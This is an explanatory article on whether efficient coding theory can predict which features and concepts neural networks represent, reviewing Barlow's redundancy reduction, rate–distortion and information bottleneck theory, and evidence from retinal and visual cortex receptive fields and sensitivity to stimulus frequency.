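# Can efficient coding theory predict which concepts neural networks will represent?

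## What efficient coding is and what it would have to predict

Efficient coding is a theory about how a system with limited resources, such as an eye, a brain or an artificial neural network, should represent its inputs. A representation is the pattern of activity inside the system that carries information about an input. Under the theory, the system uses the best representation its resources allow, given how often each input occurs and how much each kind of error matters. The physiologist Horace Barlow set out the idea in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), and neuroscientists have since used it to derive the behaviour of sensory neurons from measurements of natural scenes and sounds.

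The same reasoning might apply to artificial networks, including large language models, which learn by predicting text. These networks represent features, which are properties of the input such as the slant of an edge or the language of a sentence. Some features are also concepts, meaning that they sort things in a way a person could name or learn. If a network's concepts follow from the statistics of the world, researchers could predict whether an AI's concepts will match ours. That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that many kinds of mind will use the same concepts. It would also support the hope that an AI could learn human values because it already has the concept of them. If the concepts depend mostly on the details of each network, researchers would have to check every network separately.

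Recent work on vision gives some reason to take the idea seriously. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a deep image network built without labels or backpropagation. Each layer's weights are the few directions along which its inputs varied most across natural images. The directions with the most variance were also the ones that people found most salient and easiest to recognise, and a few thousand images were enough to find them. An untrained network also beat the 50% chance level, so some of the structure that people recognise does not come from image statistics.

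### Bits and errors

The theory uses terms from information theory. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so rare events carry more bits than common ones. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* uses the example of an animal that meets a predator one time in a thousand. Meeting a predator carries about 10 bits, and not meeting one carries almost none. Entropy is the average surprisal, here about 0.01 bits, and it measures how uncertain the animal is before it looks.

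Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty. For an input X and a representation T, it is I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), where the entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing T. The rate of a code is the average number of bits it uses per input, and its distortion is the average error it leaves. Rate–distortion theory gives the lowest rate that keeps distortion within a chosen limit, which is the minimum of I(X;T) over all codes that meet that limit.

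### Barlow's proposal

Barlow hypothesised that the function of sensory relays, the points where one set of neurons passes signals to the next, is to recode messages so that they are less redundant but lose little information. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. He assumed a noiseless pathway in which each fibre either fires or stays silent, and he let only the average number of impulses vary. To keep that number low, a relay should use outputs with few impulses for common inputs and leave those with many impulses for rare inputs.

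His smallest example already produces a feature. Two fibres, A and B, enter a relay, and two others leave it. There are four possible input states and four output states, so there are 24 ways to pair them without losing information. Using as few impulses as possible leaves only 2 of the 24, because the most common input should produce silence on both outputs and the rarest should make both fire. Suppose that A and B each fire rarely, and that B hardly ever fires without A. Silence is then the most common input and "B without A" the rarest. Under either remaining code, one output fibre fires exactly when A and B differ. This difference detector follows from the input frequencies and the aim of using few impulses, without anyone having designed it.

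The frequencies do not determine whether P or Q becomes the difference detector. Barlow noted that the choice would matter only if impulses in one fibre were penalised more heavily than impulses in the other. The number of possible codes also grows very fast with the number of input fibres, and three fibres allow 40,320 reversible codes. He supposed that genes, chance and the difficulty of building certain codes narrow the range before frequencies have any effect.

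Barlow drew three predictions from the hypothesis. Common stimuli should evoke fewer impulses, the code should change when the stimuli's probabilities change, and single outputs may correspond to rather complex features of the input. He also connected the hypothesis to concepts from the start. The physicist Ernst Mach and the statistician Karl Pearson had argued in the nineteenth century that concepts and laws of nature serve "economy of thought", and Barlow saw this as the same principle operating in higher mental processes.

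### Four ingredients

A prediction from efficient coding must specify the statistics of the inputs, a scarce resource, a measure of error, and a process that finds the code. In Barlow's example, the statistics are the frequencies of four input states, the scarce resource is impulses, the error measure allows no loss of information, and the process is a simple machine that counts inputs and assigns outputs.

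Efficient coding's predictions depend heavily on how error is measured. Sensitivity is how much a representation changes when the input changes slightly, and *Principles of perceptual representation* gives a formula by Prat-Carrabin and Woodford for the best way to distribute a limited amount of it. If the goal is to maximise information, sensitivity (measured by Fisher information) should rise with the square of a stimulus's probability, p². If the goal is to minimise squared error, it should rise only with p^(2/3). With the same inputs and the same resource, a stimulus eight times as common as another therefore gets 64 times the sensitivity in the first case and 4 times in the second.

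The process matters because a system may never reach its optimum. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) identified a family of coding problems in which every local optimum is a global one, so a learner that keeps improving cannot get stuck at a worse solution. The result concerns the matrix of similarities between responses and requires more neurons than data points. It covers some networks with a single hidden layer. Dorrell and colleagues describe the deep networks that neuroscientists train as models of the brain as "largely analytically impregnable", so predictions about those networks have to assume that training comes close enough to the optimum.

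### How the budget selects features

The simplest case that can be calculated in full has independent Gaussian components and uses squared error. Coding a component of variance σ² down to an error D takes ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. Suppose three components have variances 16, 4 and 1. The first bit should go to the component with variance 16, where it removes 12 units of error, compared with 3 or 0.75 for the others. The components with variances 16 and 4 then both have an error of 4, and further bits should be divided equally between them.

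This rule is called reverse water-filling. The system picks an error level, and each component whose variance exceeds the chosen level gets just enough bits to bring its error down to that level. The other components get no bits, and the system replaces each with its average.

| Level | Bits for variance 16 | Bits for variance 4 | Bits for variance 1 | Total bits | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
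| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ¼ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |

With a capacity of up to 1 bit, the system represents only the largest component. It adds the second above 1 bit and the third above 3 bits. Two systems in the same world can therefore have different features because one has more capacity, but the smaller system's features will be a subset of the larger one's. For correlated inputs, the same calculation applies after rotating them onto the directions of greatest variance, as the image network of 2026 did in each layer.

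The ordering holds only for the chosen error measure. If errors in the smallest component are weighted a hundred times as heavily, it behaves like a component of variance 100 and comes first in the ordering. Added requirements can matter too. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2024) gives reverse water-filling as the solution when there is no perception constraint, meaning no further requirement that the output look like a typical input.

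### Relevance to a target

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, saw this dependence as the main problem with rate–distortion theory. Whoever picks the error measure has in effect picked the features, and the theory gives no guidance on how to pick it. Their remedy was to name a second variable, Y, that the representation should be informative about. The best code then minimises

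I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where the first term is the cost of detail about the input, the second is the information kept about the target, and β sets the exchange rate between them. At β = 0 every input collapses into one state. As β grows, the code becomes as detailed as the target requires. The error measure now comes out of the calculation: merging two inputs costs little if they support nearly the same predictions about Y.

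Changing the target Y can change the features entirely, even when the inputs and the number of bits stay the same. For example, two speakers might each say two words, giving four equally common recordings. If Y is the word, the best code for any β above 1 groups the recordings by word and uses 1 bit. If Y is the speaker, the best code also uses 1 bit but groups them by speaker, which shares no information with the grouping by word.

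Barlow considered a biological version of this point. His chapter includes a rival hypothesis that relays detect "passwords", stimuli that matter for survival, such as the small moving objects at which a frog snaps. That category depends as much on what the frog eats as on how often small moving objects appear. Barlow also conceded that redundancy reduction would hinder some tasks. For example, the pupil reflex depends on the average light level, which an efficient code tends to subtract.

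Prediction is a natural goal for an animal, but it conflicts with Barlow's principle. A code that takes the future as Y keeps only what helps to predict it, whereas a code that removes redundancy may transmit only the errors in its predictions. According to *Principles of perceptual representation*, Chalk, Marre and Tkačik found in 2018 that reconstructing past stimuli favours sparse activity in selective neurons, while predicting future stimuli can favour broad activity in unselective ones.

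### Why information alone cannot pick features

Mutual information does not depend on how the information is formatted. If a reversible function f relabels the states of T, then I(X;T) = I(X;f(T)), because T can be recovered from f(T). A losslessly compressed image file contains all the information in the image, but a simple classifier would have difficulty detecting a face from the file's bits.

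*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) showed this with handwritten digits. The researchers cut each image in half and trained two encoders, one for each half, to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between their outputs. The encoders were reversible by construction, so the true mutual information was already at its maximum before training. A linear classifier given the raw pixels of the top half identifies about 85% of the digits, and one given the trained encoder's output did better. The researchers then trained the same kind of encoder to make the classifier's task hard, and accuracy fell below the raw-pixel baseline while the mutual information stayed at its maximum. The quality of the features came from the architecture and the form of the estimator.

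*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the related distinction between carrying information and having it in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina carry the identity of an object, but later stages must reformat them before a linear readout can extract it. Predicting which concepts a network will represent therefore largely means predicting how it will format information.

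Rotation is the most troublesome special case. If independent Gaussian variables have equal variance, the probability of a point depends only on its distance from the centre, so the data form a round cloud with no preferred axes. Given two such variables x₁ and x₂, (x₁+x₂)/√2 and (x₁−x₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same variances. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that no amount of data can show which pair is the real one. Unequal variances help because they stretch the cloud into an ellipse with visible axes.

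Other departures from symmetry can also break the tie. Mixtures of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can search for the directions that look least Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that independent non-Gaussian sources in a linear mixture can be recovered up to order, scale, sign and shift. Constraints on the code can do similar work:

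- A sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute activities favours particular axes. The activity pattern (1, 0) costs 1, and after a 45-degree rotation it costs about 1.41. A penalty on squared activity costs the same before and after.
- Neurons cannot fire at negative rates. Dorrell and colleagues show that this limit is enough to fix the responses of single neurons, provided that those responses differ enough from one another.
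- Noise makes stretching worthwhile, because a feature has to stand out above it. Equal noise in every direction still leaves rotations free.

These remedies are weaker for networks that transform their inputs nonlinearly, as all deep networks do. A nonlinear map can turn any distribution into a round Gaussian cloud, rotate it and map it back. This leaves the data's distribution unchanged but scrambles the features. Hyvärinen and colleagues recover the sources only with extra information, such as structure over time or a second observed variable, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) relies on sparse connections between sources and observations. Even in the linear case, nobody yet knows under what conditions sparse coding produces the striped, localised edge detectors it is famous for.

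### Four grades of prediction

Claims that efficient coding "predicts" a representation can mean quite different things, and success at one grade is weak evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the network represents a feature at all. In the Gaussian example, the component of variance 4 is absent at 1 bit and present at 3 bits. How informative such a claim is depends on the test for representation. Baker and colleagues point out that, in the loosest usage, any state that varies with a property represents it, so almost any feature would count as represented. A stricter test is whether a linear readout can recover the property.

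Precision is how finely the network codes a feature, measured in bits or as sensitivity. Sensitivity depends on the scale of measurement. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) gives the rule for converting between scales, which is that changing the input variable does not change mutual information but multiplies Fisher information by the square of the slope between the two scales. A forecast of precision must therefore specify its scale first.

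Geometry covers the angles and distances between features, and whether features line up with single neurons. The rotation problem matters here, and forecasts about geometry depend most on the assumed constraint. Researchers have found that variance falls off across dimensions in a similar, scale-free way in several species and in artificial networks. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) treats as an open question whether that pattern is universal or reflects what each system is trying to compute.

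Predictions also differ in whether someone derived the result before looking at the network or fitted it afterwards. *Neuron Optimality* describes theories of optimal function and statistical fitting as two ways of making statements about the same biological parameters, and combines them in one framework. Traditionally, the theories use little or no data and the fitting uses a lot. Many real cases fall in between. If a researcher sets the water level after measuring a network, the theory still rules out a network that codes the component of variance 1 and ignores the one of variance 4. If the researcher can also choose the error measure afterwards, the theory rules out very little. Barlow called his hypotheses "orientating ideas" and asked only that they make sense of known facts and prompt fruitful experiments. A fit made afterwards can meet that standard, but it can't predict which concepts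 an AI will have.

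## Receptive fields in the eye and visual cortex

Researchers have tested efficient coding more thoroughly in vision than anywhere else. They can measure input statistics from photographs and films of natural scenes, calculate the best code for a given resource and error measure, and compare that code with recordings from neurons. Most of these tests concern a neuron's receptive field, which is the pattern of input to which it responds, such as a bright spot on a dark background at one place in the image.

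Physiologists had described the main receptive fields of the eye and visual cortex by the early 1960s, before anyone derived them from efficient coding. The classic derivations therefore explain known facts, and their value as evidence depends on how many choices the theorists could make once they knew the answer.

### The response curve of a fly neuron

In 1981 Simon Laughlin published what many neuroscientists regard as the first experimental support for Barlow's theory. He studied large monopolar cells in the blowfly's visual system, which respond to contrast with graded signals. Each cell has a limited range of response levels. It carries the most information when it uses every level equally often, according to *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (Beyeler, Rounds et al., 2019).

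This requirement determines the shape of the response curve. If a tenth of natural contrasts lie between two values, the response should rise by a tenth of its range between them. The best curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of natural contrasts, so the response to a contrast, as a share of the maximum, equals the fraction of contrasts below it. The curve is steepest where contrasts are most common. If the noise is constant, Fisher information rises with the square of the slope, which gives the p² rule for a code that maximises information.

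Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes and compared their cumulative distribution with the cells' responses to sudden increases and decreases in contrast. The two curves were very similar. The theory had no free parameter for adjusting the shape of the predicted curve, so this is one of the clearest successes in the field.

The match was not perfect, and Park and Pillow (2026) found a better one in *Bayesian efficient coding*. They read ten data points off Laughlin's published figure and calculated the best curve for each of a family of error measures, in which the penalty for an error is its size raised to some exponent. An exponent close to zero, which corresponds to maximising information, left a typical mismatch of 0.051. An exponent of ½, which penalises the square root of the error, reduced the mismatch to 0.015. The fly's cells use mid-range responses more often and extreme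 ones less often than they would if they maximised information.

Park and Pillow tried exponents from ½ to 4 and chose ½, the smallest, because it fitted best. This exponent has some independent support, because Schaffner and colleagues derived it for an animal that repeatedly chooses between two options and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Park and Pillow note that measuring contrast on a different scale would have changed their result.

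### Whitening and centre-surround fields

Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so a retina that signalled each point separately would repeatedly send nearly the same information. We can describe this redundancy by splitting the image into spatial frequencies, which are patterns of light and dark stripes ranging from broad to fine. Natural images have far more power at low frequencies (broad stripes) than at high ones. Whitening removes the correlations by turning down the stronger frequencies until all frequencies have equal power.

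But the finest stripes are so weak that amplifying them would mostly amplify noise. In papers from 1990 and 1992, Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out the best filter given this noise. In bright light it suppresses the lowest frequencies and passes intermediate ones, but in dim light it passes only the low frequencies.

Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues (2018), in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding*, solve a simple version of this problem. The retina tries to preserve as much of the image's variance as possible, and it pays a cost for the squared activity of its output neurons, which are called ganglion cells. Let Q be the ratio of signal to noise at one frequency, and let H be a number that grows as activity gets cheaper. The best power for the filter at that frequency is

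(1/Q)(H − 1/Q),

or zero if Q is below 1/H. Taking H = 1, the table gives the result for four frequencies, and then again after the signal has become five times weaker relative to the noise.

| Stripes | Q, strong signal | Filter power | Q, weak signal | Filter power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fine | 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Very fine | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

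With a strong signal, the filter passes medium-width stripes best. A ganglion cell can do this by responding to light in a small central area and subtracting the light in a ring around it, which is the centre-surround receptive field that physiologists had found in the retina. With a weak signal, the filter passes only broad stripes, so the cell should average light over a larger area without subtracting anything. Measurements in the retina agree with both results.

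The filter turns down the strong frequencies, but they still get the most bits, which is consistent with reverse water-filling. In this model, the ratio of signal to noise power in the output is QH − 1, which is 9 for broad stripes, 1 for medium ones and 0.25 for fine ones.

The calculation gives the filter's strength at each frequency but not its phase, or how the stripes line up with one another. As Ocko and colleagues point out, this leaves the full shape of the receptive field unspecified. Many shapes would filter the image equally well, so a theorist needs a further assumption to arrive at a compact centre with a ring around it.

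Dan, Atick and Reid (1996) later tested whitening by recording from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Its signals were decorrelated in time, as the theory had predicted. Later work on the same nucleus in cats compared responses to natural movies with responses to white noise, which has no correlations to remove. Receptive fields had stronger surrounds during the movies, as whitening requires.

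A more detailed test gave mixed results. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) recorded 172 ganglion cells of four types in marmoset retinas. They fitted one model of each cell's receptive field to its responses to white noise and another to its responses to natural movies. Surrounds were stronger during movies in all four types, as the theory predicts. The theory's explanation is that stronger surrounds whiten the movies, meaning they flatten the spectrum, and the researchers calculated how much they did so. Only the ON parasol cells whitened the movies significantly, and they did so whichever stimulus the model had been fitted to.

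Eye movements pose another problem for efficient coding. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024) used stimuli that imitate the gaze shifts of marmosets and mice. These shifts made many ganglion cells fire together, both within and across cell types, and the shared activity signalled when the eye had settled on a region of high contrast. The cells were more redundant than efficient coding predicts, apparently because they combine their inputs nonlinearly, which the classic theory leaves out.

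### Retinal cell types

A primate's retina has about 20 types of ganglion cell, and each type covers the whole visual field. The most common are midget cells and parasol cells. Midget cells are more numerous, have smaller receptive fields and respond more slowly. Both kinds come in an ON version, which responds to increases in light, and an OFF version, which responds to decreases.

Ocko and colleagues asked whether this division of labour follows from the statistics of natural movies. The power in a movie falls as spatial or temporal frequency rises, so most of it lies in broad patterns that change quickly or fine patterns that change slowly. A retina could use a single type of cell for both kinds of pattern or a separate type for each.

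The advantage of specialising depends on how the penalty for activity grows with activity. If two cells specialise in the right way, the image can be reconstructed equally well and their squared activities have the same sum, but that sum is divided less evenly between them. A penalty proportional to squared activity is the same however the sum is divided. If the penalty is proportional to activity itself and the sum is 2, an even split gives a penalty of √1 + √1 = 2, while a split into 1.8 and 0.2 gives about 1.79. Ocko and colleagues proved that several cell types are better than one whenever the penalty rises more slowly than the square of activity. Here too, a constraint determines which rotation of the features a system will use.

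With a penalty proportional to activity, the best pair of cell types closely resembled parasol and midget cells in receptive field size, speed, sensitivity and number. Two types needed a third less activity than one to achieve the same reconstruction quality. A nonlinear network with four cell types produced ON and OFF versions of both.

Some of this agreement was built into the model. Ocko and colleagues chose the model's penalty on firing partly because energy use is roughly proportional to firing rate, and partly because they already knew that the retina has several cell types. They also set the activity budget so that midget cells would make up 93% of the total, as they do in parts of the primate retina. The stronger evidence is that the model predicted how the share of midget cells changes with the density of ganglion cells, which varies about a thousandfold between the centre of the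 retina and its edge. The prediction matched anatomical data with only one adjustable parameter, which set the units of density.

*Efficient coding, channel capacity, and the emergence of retinal mosaics* (2022) treats the number of simulated cells as the limited resource. As this number grew, the existing cell types became denser until, at a critical number, a new type appeared. The new types responded to faster changes over larger areas. This is what we would expect from reverse water-filling, in which a system adds features in a definite order as its capacity grows.

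The theory did less well with other animals. Ocko and colleagues could not find a good match in the mouse, whose most numerous ganglion cells seem to detect predators overhead. These cells look more like detectors for Barlow's "passwords" than parts of an efficient code for movies. A theorist could not have predicted which of the two kinds of retina to expect from the statistics of natural movies alone.

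### Sparse coding and edge detectors

Simple cells, which are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), each respond to edges at a particular position and angle. Whitening cannot explain this selectivity because it removes only correlations between pairs of points, and an edge is a relationship among many points.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding as an explanation in 1996. They described each image as a sum of learned elements, in which element b has a pattern w_b and an activity h_b. Learning looks for the elements and activities that minimise

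½ ‖image − Σ h_b w_b‖² + λ Σ f(h_b).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the image. The second is a penalty on activity, where f is often the absolute value and λ sets the penalty's weight. The elements must have a fixed length, since otherwise making them larger and the activities smaller could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The penalty favours elements that match patterns that tend to occur as a unit. Suppose an image patch contains one edge. An element shaped like that edge can describe the patch with an activity of 1, for a penalty of 1. Four independent elements that each account for a quarter of the patch's power would each need an activity of ½, for a total penalty of 2. Edges are common in natural scenes, so edge-shaped elements greatly reduce the total activity over many images.

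When Olshausen and Field applied this method to natural images, each learned element had a position, a slant and a width, and the elements resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, even though they had not programmed the system to look for edges. The sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to find features in language models descend from this work.

The resemblance was qualitative, though, and it depends on several choices. Beyeler and colleagues report that the number of elements has to be set by experiment. They also point out that the original version allowed negative activities, although neurons cannot fire at negative rates. When Patrik Hoyer required both inputs and activities to be zero or positive, the resulting elements resembled real receptive fields more closely. There is also evidence that V1 activity is less sparse than neuroscientists once thought.

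It is also doubtful whether edge detectors save much information. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) compared oriented filters with filters that remove only pairwise correlations. The oriented filters had only a small advantage on every measure of redundancy tested, including full rate–distortion curves. Redundancy reduction alone therefore gives little reason to expect edge detectors in the cortex. Sparse coding produces them mainly because it penalizes activity, and that penalty has to be justified on biological grounds.

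### Variance and human sensitivity

The tests described so far concern what single neurons respond to. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) instead predicts how sensitive people are to different visual patterns. This is a prediction about how precisely features are represented, and the features are more complex than brightness or contrast.

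The researchers divided 724 photographs into as many as 249,780 patches, removed their average pairwise correlations and turned every pixel black or white. For each patch, they used nine numbers to describe how often the possible patterns appear in a window of two by two pixels. Four of the numbers measure correlations between two pixels, four measure correlations among three, and one measures the correlation among all four. The researchers then calculated how much each number varied from patch to patch.

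They also measured human sensitivity to the same nine correlations. Four people each made 47,520 judgements about artificial textures shown for 120 milliseconds. Part of each texture contained one or two of the correlations and the rest was random, or vice versa. The participants had to locate the odd part.

The correlations that varied most in photographs were the ones people detected most easily. Horizontal and vertical pairs came first, followed by diagonal pairs, the four-pixel correlation and the three-pixel correlations. After the researchers scaled all the predictions by one factor, their similarity to the measurements was 0.987 to 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. Lists of positive numbers tend to score fairly high on this measure even if they match poorly, but the ranking needed no scale factor, and randomly reassigned data almost never matched as well. Predictions from the photographs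 also matched how people responded to pairs of correlations, with a similarity of 0.953 to 0.977.

One part of the prediction failed. The four-pixel correlation varies two to six times as much in the positive direction as in the negative, but people were at most 1.2 times as sensitive to positive values as to negative ones.

A more general difficulty is that the theory makes opposite predictions for the retina and the cortex. It predicts that retinal neurons turn down the most variable signals, which is called whitening, whereas Hermundstad and colleagues predict that the cortex devotes more resources to them. Both predictions follow from the same model. When signals are strong compared with the noise in the input, the best gain falls as variance rises, and when they are weak, it rises with variance. Hermundstad and colleagues argue that the second case applies to the cortex because it has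 to estimate complex features from few samples. The argument is reasonable, but a theorist who didn't know which case applied could have explained either result.

Work on mice gives weaker support for a similar link. Bolaños, Orlandi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex*, made images of four textures and scrambled versions that had the same contrast and frequencies but lacked the more complex statistics. When a texture and its scrambled version were statistically similar, mice found it harder to tell them apart, and the responses of their visual cortex to the two were also harder to tell apart. The relationship was stronger in the secondary visual area than in V1. We would expect this if the cortex adapts to image statistics, but the researchers did not calculate an optimal code, so the results cannot show that the mice use one.

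### A deep network built from image statistics

Most work on efficient coding covers only the early stages of vision. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner asked whether the same principle could produce the more complex features of later stages. They followed Hermundstad and colleagues in assuming that later stages should favour features with high variance.

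Their network has 11 layers. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters. Eight detect edges at different angles, and the ninth keeps the coarse structure of the image. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the filter outputs varied most across 10,000 photographs. Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

To test whether people could recognise the features, the researchers took the 50 channels with the highest variance in the last layer. For each channel, they collected the images that produced the highest activity and those that produced the lowest. Participants saw 24 images from one of these sets and had to choose which of two other groups they resembled. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

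| Network | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | One million labelled images | 96% |
| Efficient coding in every layer | 10,000 images without labels | 87% |
| Untrained | None | 68% |
| Efficient coding in the last layer only | 10,000 images without labels | 60% |

In the control (last row), the earlier layers are random, and finding the directions of greatest variance does not produce recognisable features. The features become recognisable only when every layer builds on an efficient code in the layer below.

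People tended to recognise high-variance features faster, but the correlation between a channel's variance rank and reaction time was only moderate (0.37).

The researchers then compared the network with fMRI scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. They used the activity in each layer to predict responses in higher areas of the visual cortex. The network trained with efficient coding predicted these responses much better than an untrained network did. Training it further to classify labelled images improved the predictions from the sixth layer onwards. With only 1,000 training images, this combination did clearly better than ordinary supervised training, but with 10,000 images the two did about equally well.

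Image statistics therefore account for much of what makes a feature recognisable, but not all of it. The edge filters were fixed in advance, so the network did not have to discover the features that sparse coding was designed to explain. Passi, Robinson and Bonner also found that labels were still necessary for good classification and for the best match with the brain. They chose principal components over several alternatives, partly because the solution is unique. The procedure determines the features, but nobody could predict them without running it and looking at the images.

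The paper predicts that if people in future experiments look at images with unfamiliar statistics, without any task or feedback, their visual systems will adapt to the features that vary most, perhaps within minutes or hours.

### How the error measure changes the prediction

Hermundstad and colleagues reversed the usual prediction by assuming a different kind of noise. Park and Pillow showed that changing the error measure can also reverse it. They began with two independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 10, and three codes that leave different amounts of uncertainty about them.

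| Code | Remaining uncertainty | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| B | 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| C | 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

A system that maximises information should minimise the product, so it would pick code A, which ignores the second variable. Code B gives the smallest sum, and code C gives the smallest squared error. The choice of error measure can therefore determine whether a system represents a feature at all, even when the components are equally variable.

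Park and Pillow then apply the idea to receptive fields. They consider a population of neurons that responds to correlated inputs and has limited total power. They again measure error with an adjustable exponent, where larger exponents put more weight on the directions with the most uncertainty. In one example, two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so the variance along their shared direction is 19 times the variance along the direction in which they differ. The noise has the same correlations as the inputs. To maximise information, the neurons should whiten the inputs, which reduces that ratio to 1. To minimise squared error, they should leave it at 19. With an exponent of 4, they should increase it to about 51, which makes the responses more correlated than the inputs.

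Atick and Redlich had found that whitening is a bad strategy when the signal is weak, and Park and Pillow found that it can be bad even when the signal is strong. Park and Pillow also reject the common view that maximising information is the safest assumption when nobody knows what the brain minimises.

The target of the code can have a similar effect. Chalk, Marre and Tkačik placed efficient, predictive and sparse coding in one framework, where the modeller chooses how much capacity the neurons have and whether they should encode the past or predict the future. When noise is low, neurons that encode the past should always decorrelate their inputs, while those that predict the future should decorrelate them or do the opposite, depending on the statistics of the stimulus. The framework might explain why sensory neurons are so varied, but only if researchers can determine the purpose of each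 group of neurons before looking at its responses.

So much freedom makes it easy to fit a theory to the data. Park and Pillow also studied H1, a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. The best exponent was 5.75 if they assumed the fly expects the motion used in the laboratory, and 8.5 if they assumed it expects more extreme motion. For Laughlin's cells, the best exponent had been ½. Nobody had predicted these values, though flies may need to avoid large errors about motion more than large errors about contrast. Park and Pillow describe the H1 result as a fit to one recording, and they acknowledge that different combinations of constraint and error measure can explain the same neuron equally well.

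### Learning and redundancy

In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) found that practice at visual tasks made neurons more redundant. If the brain reduces redundancy, we might expect practice to make them less redundant. The researchers trained each of two macaques to tell horizontal patterns from vertical ones and, in a separate task, to tell the two diagonals apart. Over several weeks, they recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual hierarchy.

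They measured redundancy by subtracting the Fisher information the recorded neurons actually carried from the amount they would have carried if their random fluctuations were independent. They estimated the latter by shuffling the trials. Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training, grew in all four cases, and was largest when the monkeys performed best. By the end, about half of the information in an average neuron was redundant.

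Each neuron carried more information after training, and in three of the four cases the recorded group as a whole did too. Redundancy did not rise consistently when the monkeys looked at the same patterns without doing the task, so the change was probably not a permanent rewiring of the path from the eye. Liu and colleagues think that feedback from later areas spreads information about the task among the neurons in V4.

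Barlow used "redundancy" to mean unused capacity, whereas Liu and colleagues measured information that neurons share, so their result does not directly refute him. Park and Pillow point out that a code can use all of its capacity even when its neurons share information. The result does contradict later theories in which learning and attention improve the code by removing shared fluctuations.

Sharing information could even be efficient if a later area can read only some of the neurons. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, training slightly reduced the total information in 256 model neurons but increased the information available from small groups, most of all for the smallest groups. Recordings from mice also suggest that the number of neurons is not always the scarce resource, at least for a simple task. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026)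 analysed 8,991 neurons in the visual cortex while mice looked at 32 striped patterns. About 600 of the neurons were enough to identify the pattern almost perfectly, although this estimate assumes that the neurons fluctuate independently, and the natural world contains far more than 32 patterns.

A theorist could therefore add a limit on how many neurons a later area can read and then describe the redundancy in V4 as efficient, but that would be an explanation after the fact. A different theory, in which sensory neurons combine what the eye sees with what the brain already expects, predicted the increase in redundancy before the experiment.

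## Sensitivity to orientation, hue and number in trained networks

If a network codes its inputs efficiently, it should be most sensitive to the values that occur most often in them. A small change in a common orientation, hue or number should alter the network's activity more than the same change in a rare one. Researchers can test this prediction by measuring how often each value occurs and how strongly a trained network responds to small changes around it.

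Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, derived how large the effect should be for a population of N neurons with a total firing rate of R. Each neuron responds to a limited range of some stimulus s, such as the angle of an edge. The population can pack neurons more densely in some ranges than in others, which also makes each neuron more selective there, and it can let some neurons fire faster than others. If d(s) is the density of neurons and g(s) is their peak firing rate, Fisher information is proportional to d(s)²g(s). When p(s) is the probability of each stimulus, the population that maximises information has

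d(s) = N p(s) and g(s) = R.

This gives the same p² rule for Fisher information as before, so the smallest change the population can detect is proportional to 1/p(s). If one value is twice as common as another, the population can detect changes half as large around the more common value. If the goal is to minimise squared error, Fisher information rises only as p^(1/2). This exponent is smaller than the ⅔ in Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's formula because firing rates can vary too.

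*Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2016) found that the information-maximising version of efficient coding theory agreed well with animal recordings and human thresholds for several properties of sights and sounds.

### From frequencies to Weber's law

Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable change in a magnitude is proportional to that magnitude. Someone who can barely tell 10 dots from 12 should barely be able to tell 20 from about 24.

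The law follows from the formula above if the probability of a magnitude is inversely proportional to its size, so that 20 is half as common as 10. Then p(s) = k/s, where k is a constant, and the detection threshold 1/p(s) is s/k, which is proportional to s. The number of neurons whose preferred values lie below s is the integral of Nk/s, which is Nk ln s plus a constant. Equal ratios therefore take up equal distances on the internal scale. For magnitudes from 1 to 1,000, a third of the neurons cover 1 to 10, a third cover 10 to 100, and a third cover 100 to 1,000.

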